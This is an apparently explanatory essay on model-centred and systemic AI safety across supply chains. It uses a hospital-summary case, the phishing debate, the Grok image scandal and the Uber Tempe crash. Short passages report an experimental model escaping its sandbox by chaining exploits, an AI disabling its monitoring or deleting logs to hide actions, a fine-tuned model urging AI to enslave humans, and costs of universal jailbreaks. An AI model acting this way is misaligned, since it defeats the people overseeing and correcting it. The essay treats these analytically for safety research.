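# Systemic and model-centred approaches to AI safety along the supply chain

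## Models, systems and the parties that build them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or unintended behaviour. Much of that work concerns the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. But few people use a model on its own. Other organisations stand between the company that trains it and the person who relies on its output. They supply data and computing, write the software around the model, and deploy the finished product. All these parties and their contributions make up the AI supply chain. A model-centred approach to safety concentrates on the model's abilities and behaviour, while a systemic approach covers dangers across the whole supply chain and gives each party its own safety tasks. The choice of emphasis helps determine who must run which tests and who is held responsible when somebody gets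 hurt.

### Where the model ends

Legal duties can depend on whether something is an AI model or an AI system, a distinction that everyday talk of "the AI" hides. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions and screened 896 academic papers. They found about twice as many definitions of "AI system" as of "AI model", and traced most of the official ones to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body whose successive texts had blurred the distinction between the two terms. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system would then consist of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that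 connects the parts.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes much the same distinction. Under the Act, a model is an essential component of a system, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission's help desk for the Act applies this distinction to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through a series of actions. An agent usually has some form of interface, so it normally counts as a system with a model inside it. Safety engineers tend to define "AI system" more broadly, to include the permissions and the people through which a model acts, and this broader definition is the useful one for tracing harm.

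Two of the disputes that Sun and colleagues discuss show why the boundary between model and system matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added around the model had elicited the obscene output. In the Italian dispute, the problem was in the model itself. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures for users. These disclosures changed the service, but any personal data the model had absorbed in training may have remained in it.

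### Two approaches to safety

Model-centred work relies largely on tests. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes most safety evaluations as measuring either capabilities (what a model can do, such as help with a cyber intrusion) or propensities (how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters or deceives). The developer then adds safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests or by limiting access to it. The largest companies also publish frameworks in which they set capability thresholds and commit to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one.

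Safety work on the model itself is worthwhile because others may build many products on one general-purpose model, meaning a model that can do many kinds of task. A flaw in the model reaches all of those products unless something downstream catches it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), a sharp critique of model-centred safety, compares this to what reliability engineers call common-mode failure, where the backup copies share the defect of the original. The developer can protect every product with one correction, whereas a hospital cannot retrain a model that it reaches only over the internet.

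Benchmarks mostly leave out the setting in which a model is used. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on 1,331 AI incidents involving children and concludes that a model can pass every benchmark and still do severe harm, for example when a school has not configured it for its pupils' ages. The incidents show that passing benchmarks is not enough to make a model safe, but they cannot show how much harm the benchmarks prevented.

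A systemic analysis starts from hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses "hazard" to mean a state of the system that leads to loss under the worst surrounding conditions. The paper takes this method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers learned long ago that hazards can arise from how parts interact even when no part has failed. Inspecting each component on its own would miss such a hazard.

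Most people in the field combine systemic and model-centred approaches. Carlucci and colleagues call their methods complementary to model-focused evaluation. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools), the permissions and the oversight, and proposes one architecture to deal with both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, likewise includes system evaluations and the assessment of downstream effects. Even Singhal grants that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower real risk. The remaining disagreement is over where to put limited effort and legal duties, although some writers deny that safety can be a property of a model at all. The term "systemic risk" can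 mislead here, because in EU law it means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, so managing it is largely a duty attached to models.

### An invented case: summaries of doctors' notes

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads all the notes doctors have written about a patient and produces a half-page summary before each appointment. Six parties are involved. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying model, the application builder is the company that turned it into a medical product, and the deployer is the hospital, which uses the product in its work. EU law has its own names for these roles. A cloud host runs the servers, a data supplier sold the developer sample notes for training, and a doctor reads the summary.

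| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, and as much customer traffic as contracts allow | The model's parameters and the timing of updates | Access to the model, for one customer or for all |
| Cloud host | Server load, faults and intrusions; normally not what the notes mean | Hardware, storage and access controls | The servers |
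| Data supplier | The sample notes it collected and labelled | The next batch of data | Future deliveries, but not what the model has already learned |
| Application builder | Its own instructions to the model, its filters and its error logs | Those instructions, the choice of notes to send, the layout of the summary | The product, or one feature of it |
| Hospital | Its patients, staff, routines and complaints | Who uses the software, for which patients, with how much time to check | Use on its own wards |
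| Doctor | The summary, the patient and, given time, the original notes | The decision about treatment | Reliance on a particular summary |

The builder instructs the model through a prompt, a standing text sent with each request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add its own prompt and see only that one, though all the prompts shape the output. The builder may also have no control over changes to the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists updates beyond the system owner's control as one reason the usual engineering arguments for safety fit AI badly.

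Suppose the builder tests its product in spring with a prompt that limits summaries to 150 words. In June the developer releases an update that follows length limits more strictly, which is an improvement by the developer's own tests. Summaries of long files now lose their last lines, and this hospital's doctors record drug allergies at the end of the file. The hospital has meanwhile shortened its appointments because the summaries saved time. A doctor reads a fluent summary that mentions no allergy and prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Every part worked as its maker had specified. The hazard came from combining a summary that omitted the allergy with an appointment too short for the doctor to open the file.

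If the builder had instead used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, updates would have taken effect only if the builder installed them. The developer also could not have withdrawn the builder's copy if a fault came to light.

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer. Its maker bought a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors could dictate comments into the report. Brown's main practical point is that information has to travel both ways along the supply chain. A hospital needs to know how its suppliers built the parts to meet its own legal duties, and when it finds a fault, it needs a way to tell the supplier who can fix it.

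### Why the chain is not a line of factories

The developer of an AI component usually keeps it and runs it for all its customers, whereas a brake pad factory hands its pads over to the car maker. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes chains in which data flows connect the parties at the moment of use. Each time the doctor opens a file, text travels from the hospital to the builder, on to the developer's model, and back. Because the developer still runs the component, it can change it at any time. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers' contracts typically reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming liability for what happens through its use. A small customer cannot bargain over these terms because it depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on it.

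The path of the data can also vary from one run to the next. For instance, if software detects a face in a video, it may call a separate recognition service that has its own suppliers. If it detects no face, that part of the chain does not form.

A firm can also hold several positions in the chain. In the typical chain that Cobbe and colleagues draw, a single company hosts another firm's AI service, sells its own AI service to a third firm, and hosts the finished application. Providers may also use customers' data to improve their models, in which case a customer such as a hospital is a supplier too.

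Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have since charted these ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 big model providers, they ran an automated search through more than 13,000 public documents and recorded relationships among about 9,700 actors. The resulting network contains loops. The data-labelling company Scale AI, for example, has prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a bad labelling rule there could have reached four competitors. The links also change over time. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues described OpenAI as tied exclusively to Microsoft's cloud, while the newer records include OpenAI serving its models on Google's. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had a wrong status, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked. The map is most detailed around the large model companies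 and leaves out private deals, so its coverage is probably weakest at the far end of the chain, where hospitals are.

A party in such a network generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but loses track after that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". To judge the risk of the hospital software, somebody would need to understand both how the developer made the model and how this hospital uses it, and they conclude that in many cases nobody does. They call regulation by risk management "arguably not appropriate" for these chains, which seems too strong. Part of the horizon comes from secrecy and contract terms, which law can change, and they themselves suggest remedies such as tracking data flows and asking customers about their purposes. They are right that such checks reach only a step or two along the chain, but in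 the allergy case it would have helped a good deal if the developer had told the builder, one step away, about the June update.

### Four ways of being responsible

The word "responsible" also causes confusion once the patient has been harmed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the hospital's task of giving its doctors enough time to check the summaries. Causal responsibility means being a cause. The developer is causally responsible for the missing allergy because the old version of the model would have kept that line in. Legal responsibility means liability to a sanction such as damages. The builder is liable in negligence if it owed the patient a duty of care, broke that duty by not retesting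 after the update, and so caused a harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. Moral responsibility means that an actor has to justify what it did and may deserve blame. A hospital manager who read a complaint about missing allergies and left the software running is morally responsible because the manager understood the danger and could have chosen otherwise.

Porter and colleagues define a cause broadly, as any necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the result. By this definition, the word limit, the short appointments, the update and the software are all causes. But Porter and colleagues hold that software can only be a cause and have tasks. It bears neither legal nor moral responsibility, because it is not a legal person and does not act voluntarily.

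Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary, but not sufficient, for liability and moral responsibility. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that vicarious liability is a legal exception to the causal requirement. An employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's wrongs without having causally contributed to the harm.

Porter and colleagues offer a different kind of criteria for role responsibility. A party's task should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the available means, and compatible with its other duties. The instruction "Check every summary against the full notes" is clear, but it is not achievable in a ten-minute appointment with a thick file, so a hospital that relies on it lacks the safeguard it has documented.

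### Many hands, and sometimes none

Two difficulties recur in applying these senses to a real supply chain. The older is the "problem of many hands", a phrase that Ryan and colleagues credit to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum listed this problem in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reworked the four for machine learning. Ryan and colleagues met the problem in a tool they were building to predict complications for patients with Type II diabetes. Unknown staff at different clinics had entered its training data over many years, and nobody could now say who was responsible for a misleading value. Cobbe and colleagues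 argue that supply chains make the problem worse because the contributors belong to separate organisations, each in control of its own component.

The "responsibility gap" is a different problem. A complete list of contributors may include nobody who meets the conditions for blame or liability, because nobody could properly foresee or control what the AI system did. The developer could not have known where this hospital records allergies, and the hospital did not know about the update. Ryan and colleagues report one favourable view of such gaps, that they spare individuals unfair blame. They reject the option of leaving these gaps open, partly because nobody learns from an accident for which nobody is responsible, and partly because blame tends to fall anyway on the person nearest the harm, who is often the easiest to sue. Researchers call that person, here the doctor, a "liability sink".

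*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes to allocate responsibility according to each actor's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. For any accident, lawsuit or safety rule along the supply chain, this means asking what the hazard was, who knew of it, who could act and who had the duty to act.

In the penicillin case, knowledge of the hazard, the ability to act on it and the duty to do so were split between different parties. The hazard was that a hurried doctor would rely on a summary that left out the allergy. No party knew of the whole hazard. The developer knew about the update, the builder about the word limit, and the hospital about the short appointments. Almost any of them could have acted, the builder most easily, by changing one line of its prompt. The only duty anybody had spelled out was the doctor's duty to check.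 A contract requiring the developer to announce updates, and the builder to retest on the hospital's own files after each one, would have given the duty to a party able to carry it out.

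## The dispute over whether safety can belong to a model

A warning about the June update would have helped the hospital, but many companies and lawmakers also want developers to supply a model that is already safe when others start to build on it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that for most kinds of misuse, no developer can do this. Their main reason was that a model often lacks the information that separates a harmful request from a harmless one, and better training cannot supply it. Seven weeks later Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. The exchange matters for assigning duties along the supply chain because a developer can fulfil a duty to make a model safe only for hazards that a change to the model can remove.

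### The phishing email

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone into opening a harmful web page or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor had found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails from public information about a person. But the email itself is ordinary. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harmful content is on the page behind the link, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model.

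A marketing department and a fraudster can send a model the same request for an email, word for word. Writing the email would help the fraudster, but refusing would also deny the marketing department. A more capable model could not tell the two requests apart either, because their text is identical. The fraudster also does not need a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but that this would not reduce the phishing problem.

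They reasoned the same way about disinformation. They cited research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask a scrupulously truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They also argued that most questions a terrorist seeking biological weapons would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing to assist with any bioengineering.

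The argument proves that a model judging requests by their text alone will make mistakes. It does not show how much those mistakes matter, and the essay's exceptions depend on that.

### When a blanket refusal is worth its cost

Some outputs are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor give as examples sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, and they want developers to train models to refuse requests for the images. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person pictured consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, but absurd for it to refuse all requests for emails.

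The correction amounts to a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the share of requests of some kind that come from people who mean harm, *H* the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *B* the benefit that an honest user loses through a refusal. Refusing every such request is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If one in a thousand requests for a business email comes from a fraudster, *H* has to be more than 999 times *B*. For requests to undress someone in a photograph, *p* is far higher and honest users lose little. The model has equally little information about the sender's purpose in both cases, but this matters much less with the photographs.

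*H* counts only harm that the refusal prevents. A refusal barely hinders a fraudster who can write the email by hand or get it from another model. Narayanan and Kapoor call the relevant quantity marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. Earlier, with a larger group of researchers, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent.

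The first of those judgments is now outdated. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025, which typically require ten years' experience. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within a year or two. The choice of baseline is also a problem, because if each developer compares its new model only with a competitor's last one, a series of small increases can add up to a large risk that nobody has assessed.

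### Four recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor drew four recommendations from their argument. One is that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Another is that anyone debating whether to release a model openly should assess its marginal risk.

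Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted to change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They argued that any model can be misused, so testers should find out what attackers can do with it that they couldn't do before. For instance, testers could check whether AI can run a whole attack, from scanning a victim's social media profile to taking over the account. This would give defenders early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outside groups to lead the work because developers have an incentive not to look. A developer that shows its own model is good at hacking, and has no way to prevent that use, has to admit that it is releasing a tool for attackers. They added that outside groups have funders and interests of their own.

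They did see one advantage in models that a company hosts itself. The company's analysts can review an account after hundreds of queries, perhaps with evidence from an actual attack, while the model has to answer or refuse each query immediately. They therefore proposed that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

The essay is narrower than its title suggests. It deals mainly with misuse, and says that its argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias, accidents and reward hacking (where a model scores well by means its designers did not intend). It leaves aside people's reliance on faulty legal or medical advice, where it accepts that studying models makes sense.

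### O'Keefe's reply

O'Keefe thought the essay made important points and some incorrect ones. In the reply, "model property" means only that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. Finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, so O'Keefe objects to blanket statements that rule out either approach.

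The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge a model safe without knowing how people will use it, and answer that people rarely can. O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can reduce harm. They can both be right, just as better brakes make a car safer even though nobody can call a journey safe without knowing the driver and the road. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that red teaming and aligning models are not useless. The two sides still disagree about how many hazards a developer can usefully tackle in the model, and some of the answers have changed since 2024.

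### Hazards that depend on the setting

Some hazards hardly exist until an organisation uses the model. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. It had learned this bias from past hiring decisions, and the employer used it without meaningful oversight or a way for candidates to contest the result. Terren would assess the deploying organisation as well as the tool: its incentives, its readiness, its lines of accountability and its ability to notice new harms. A small personnel firm with an off-the-shelf tool differs greatly in these respects from a multinational with lawyers and auditors. The example does not wholly support the systemic side, because the bias was in the tool and its developer could have tested for it, although only the employer could give a rejected candidate a hearing.

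Since 2024, the argument has changed most in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that year that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the agent. UK AISI now reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Models can therefore help with a step that the 2024 essay counted among the practical obstacles. A vaccine researcher with a failed experiment may still ask the same question as a terrorist, but answering the terrorist could now do more harm, which strengthens the case for refusing some honest researchers.

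To give those researchers access, Wybitul (2025) proposes software that sorts the model's output into risk categories and releases sensitive output only to users with the right verification, such as a confirmed institutional affiliation. Systems that guess a user's purpose from the conversation are easy to fool, since anyone can claim to work in a laboratory. The identity check, which is part of the AI system rather than the model, would supply the information about the user that the model lacks. This approach suits virology, where relatively few people need the dangerous answers. It would do little against phishing, because nearly everybody has a legitimate reason to write emails.

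### Hazards that travel with the model

Loss of control is a harder case for the 2024 essay. It occurs when an AI system escapes its operators' direction, for example by disabling the software that monitors it, without any user wanting it to. The phishing argument depends on a person who hides a purpose from the model, and here there may be no such person. The hazard comes from the model's own tendencies, which are present in every product built on it.

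Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure code. The retrained model then gave malicious advice in reply to unrelated questions and said that AI should enslave humans. Singhal takes this as a reason to regulate training data. The experiment is also good evidence for O'Keefe's position, because the fault appeared in conversations that had nothing to do with code. An application builder could have tested its product thoroughly and still missed the fault, whereas whoever trained the model was well placed to look for such side effects.

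The setting still determines how much damage a bad tendency can do. A deceptive model with no network access is less dangerous than one that holds an administrator's passwords. The setting can also determine whether an act is a violation at all. Deleting a log file is routine maintenance when the operator has ordered it, but sabotage when the model does it to hide what it has done. Addressing loss of control therefore requires both testing the model for bad tendencies and limiting its permissions in case the tests miss one.

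A model's capabilities can weaken such limits. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) mentions a developer's disclosure that an experimental model chained together several software exploits to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A sandbox that contained an earlier model may fail to contain a more capable one, so the people who build sandboxes need to know what the model can do.

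### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers have moved much of their protection outside the trained network. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counts three things as a model's safeguards: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. Strictly speaking, only refusal training changes the model. The filters and monitors are parts of an AI system, even when one company supplies everything and sells it under the model's name.

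In July 2026 FAR.AI compared the safeguards that four leading models use against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. For each model, it estimated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

| Model | Result of FAR.AI's tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | No universal jailbreak found; estimated cost above $14,000 |
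| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No universal jailbreak found; estimated cost above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Universal jailbreak found for under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 across every field tested; $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The costs assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and little expertise. For some models, a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also warns that the two stronger models were shown to withstand only the attacks it tried. But the spread is too wide for these uncertainties to explain, and FAR.AI reports that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. A duty to match those defences would be achievable, which is one of the conditions that Porter and colleagues set for role responsibility.

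These results weaken the 2024 essay's claim that adversaries can easily evade a model's alignment. It was no longer easy for two of the four models, at least for attackers of this kind. The results do not affect the phishing argument, because FAR.AI tested requests that were obviously harmful. They also give a new reason to look at the whole supply of models. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so society's protection depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach, and Anthropic cannot improve that protection by strengthening Claude.

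Filters and refusals also leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Anthropic accepts that a determined attacker may get past the safeguards around a model, and considers controlling what the model knows to be more robust. In earlier work, the company filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. It later showed that developers can confine such knowledge to a subset of parameters that can be removed. Filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a company that also wanted a version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train a second model.

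*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, recommends combining controls on the training data, the parameters and the surrounding system, because each fails in a different way. The open problems it lists include the dual use of knowledge and models' ability to combine what they have learned in new ways, which might let a model work out from harmless information what its developer had filtered out.

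### Models that no host watches

Open-weight models are a difficult case for both sides of the dispute. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can leave out the filters and monitors, and has no account for a company to review. More training can also remove the model's refusals, because these are a shallow change in behaviour that leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

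Safeguards at the two ends of the supply chain still work when attackers run a model themselves. At one end, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended defences such as email scanners, which can catch a phishing message regardless of which model wrote it. At the other end, a model that never learned how to do something dangerous is harder to misuse than one that only refuses to do it, which supports O'Keefe's position. The safeguards in between, in which developers have invested heavily, protect only against attackers who use a hosted service.

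Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that, if defences belong mainly outside models, open and closed release might differ little in safety. That holds for phishing, but it is less convincing for hazards with weak downstream defences, such as laboratory-made pathogens, for which there is no equivalent of a spam filter. The question matters in practice because open-weight models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, according to a UK AISI estimate that draws on outside data. When another company hosts an open-weight model for its customers, it can monitor how they use it, so the proposal to require every host to watch for misuse would restore part of the monitoring lost through open release.

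### Sexual images made without consent

Intimate images show how these arguments apply across the supply chain, because several parties can act but none of them knows the decisive fact.

| Party | What it may know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The request and the uploaded photograph, if it hosts the model | Keep nude images out of the training data, train refusals, filter outputs |
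| App builder | Who its users are and what it advertises to them | Restrict, redesign or remove the feature |
| App store | The app's stated purpose, its behaviour in review, complaints | Reject an update or remove the app |
| Hosting firm | Its customer's identity and complaints, rarely the individual images | Suspend the customer |
| Social platform | Who posted the photograph, who asked for the change, how far the result spread | Block or remove posts, suspend accounts |

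Only the person in the picture can say for certain whether they consented. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law passed in 2025, lets victims use that knowledge by requiring platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent when a victim notifies them. By then the image exists and others may have copied it. The voluntary commitments that the White House collected in 2024 also covered earlier stages of the supply chain. Some model developers promised to remove nude images from the training data of certain models, and payment companies promised to help cut off businesses that sell abusive images.

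The Grok case strained this arrangement. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in early 2026 also owned the social platform X, so one corporate group was the developer, app builder and platform. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter somebody's photograph, and the account posted the result publicly.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from that account between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which suggests more than 23,000 in all.

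On 8 January X limited image creation through the account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that the separate Grok app still made images for free. Mahima Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) dates X's announcement of further restrictions to 14 January. According to Conger and colleagues, the account was no longer supposed to produce images of real people in revealing clothing for anyone. It then mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

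AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides the best measurement of the effect. In a sample from the last week of December, about half of the account's images showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10 per cent. X made its announcement only on the 14th, so the paywall or some unannounced filter probably accounts for much of the fall. Users may also have asked for fewer such pictures once the scandal broke. On Grok's own website and app, people could still generate far more explicit images, including full nudity.

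If xAI had made the underlying model safer, the website and the app should have improved too, assuming the same model served them and X. The company reduced the harm on X but left the website and the app open. It used the kind of blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor had defended for nude images, which also blocks people who want swimsuit pictures of themselves. X could have refused more selectively, because it has a record of which account posted a photograph and which account is asking to change it. When the two accounts differ, consent is doubtful. An image model given only the picture and the request cannot compare the accounts.

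Pressure to change the Grok app came from an app store. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden, three senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. NBC News later obtained a letter showing that Apple had privately threatened to do so. In Apple's account, quoted by MacTech (2026), X had largely resolved its violations but the Grok app had not, so Apple rejected Grok's update and demanded more changes. Apple approved a later submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. No published count shows how much abuse this prevented, and Apple's review does not extend to Grok's website. The stores are also not consistently strict. A letter to Apple from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cites an investigation that found dozens of "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

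On this evidence, the group that ran Grok and X did the most to reduce the flood of public images, by changing its service, and Apple got the group to make changes to the app that it had not made unprompted. The case also shows that much of the marginal risk came from the setting. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok, but Grok was a free tool inside a social network that published whatever it made, which was new. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images are hard to compare, but Grok's output over nine days was clearly far larger.

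The parties have since tried to place legal responsibility at opposite ends of the chain. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November Virginia and Oregon sued the companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" of a plan to win users for a lagging product (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The courts have not yet decided who is right, and a user can be liable for making an image even if the company was wrong to make it so easy.

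### Whose judgment the model carries

The states' complaint is about a decision by executives, and Singhal wants people to describe AI incidents this way, asking who decided as well as what the model did. *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) takes the systemic critique further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who were concerned that a model lacks context. Singhal adds that even the judgment a model exercises comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Singhal argues that when commentators report that a model "went rogue", it has overstepped limits set by people who had not anticipated the situation, and it then takes the blame that belongs to them. This is the reverse of what happens when a doctor serves as a liability sink.

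The fallacy in Singhal's title is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. Singhal contrasts definitions of safety and security to show why this is wrong. An international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Security in computing usually means enforcing a policy. The policy's owner divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and mechanisms keep the system out of the unauthorised ones. The leading developers' safety frameworks fit the definition of security better. The developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards suffice. A company can comply fully with such a policy while the products built on its model remain unsafe.

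Singhal concedes that these frameworks already consider deployment and the harm that remains after safeguards, and that a model's capabilities are a reasonable place to start. Singhal objects to letting the developer decide which risks everyone else must tolerate. The objection is persuasive as a point about authority, but it does not establish how well the safeguards work, which Singhal expressly leaves open. FAR.AI's results suggest that their effectiveness differs enormously between companies. Singhal's account of "rogue" models is less convincing. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer does harm whether or not its developer had set a limit on that behaviour, and knowing who ranked its training answers may not help to stop the next break-in.

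Singhal therefore proposes setting rules in advance on which data developers may use for training, and enforcing them with evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Published principles for a model's conduct would also bind the company that trains it, and independent auditors would check the company's practice. Developers would test new combinations of data in small, bounded domains before using them more widely. A developer that refused to register its training practices with a public authority would be legally liable for every harm people reported from its model, unless it could show that the model did not cause the harm.

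This last proposal would give secretive developers a strong reason to disclose more, but it works poorly when several parties cause a harm together. The developer in the penicillin case could not clear its model, because the June update helped cause the omission. It would have to answer for the injury, although it did not control the builder's word limit or the length of the hospital's appointments. Unless the law also made the builder and the hospital responsible for their own tasks, they would have less reason to retest the summaries or give doctors time to open the file.

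## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe: mapping who was responsible for what

Before each party in a supply chain can be held responsible for its tasks, someone has to list the tasks and work out who has each one. Ryan and colleagues, researchers in computer science and law at the University of York, developed a method for this and applied it to a well-documented fatal crash. In March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added the automated driving system and employed a safety driver to take over in an emergency. Investigators found failings in the software, the company and the government's oversight, but a court convicted only the safety driver.

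### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them, and does not assign blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash second by second from data the car recorded.

The car was travelling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road shortly before 10 p.m. Its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", the label for an unknown object.

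These switches led the software to mispredict Herzberg's movement. It normally predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the past positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. It therefore kept predicting that Herzberg would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking across the road.

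Some misclassification is normal in an experimental system. But the software around the classifier discarded an object's history each time its label changed, a flaw that engineers could correct without training a better model.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, because a mistaken prediction could otherwise make it brake violently. During that second the software could recheck the hazard and the driver could take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. After the wait, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe. By then hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the system prepared to slow the car gently, and an alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg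 at 39 mph.

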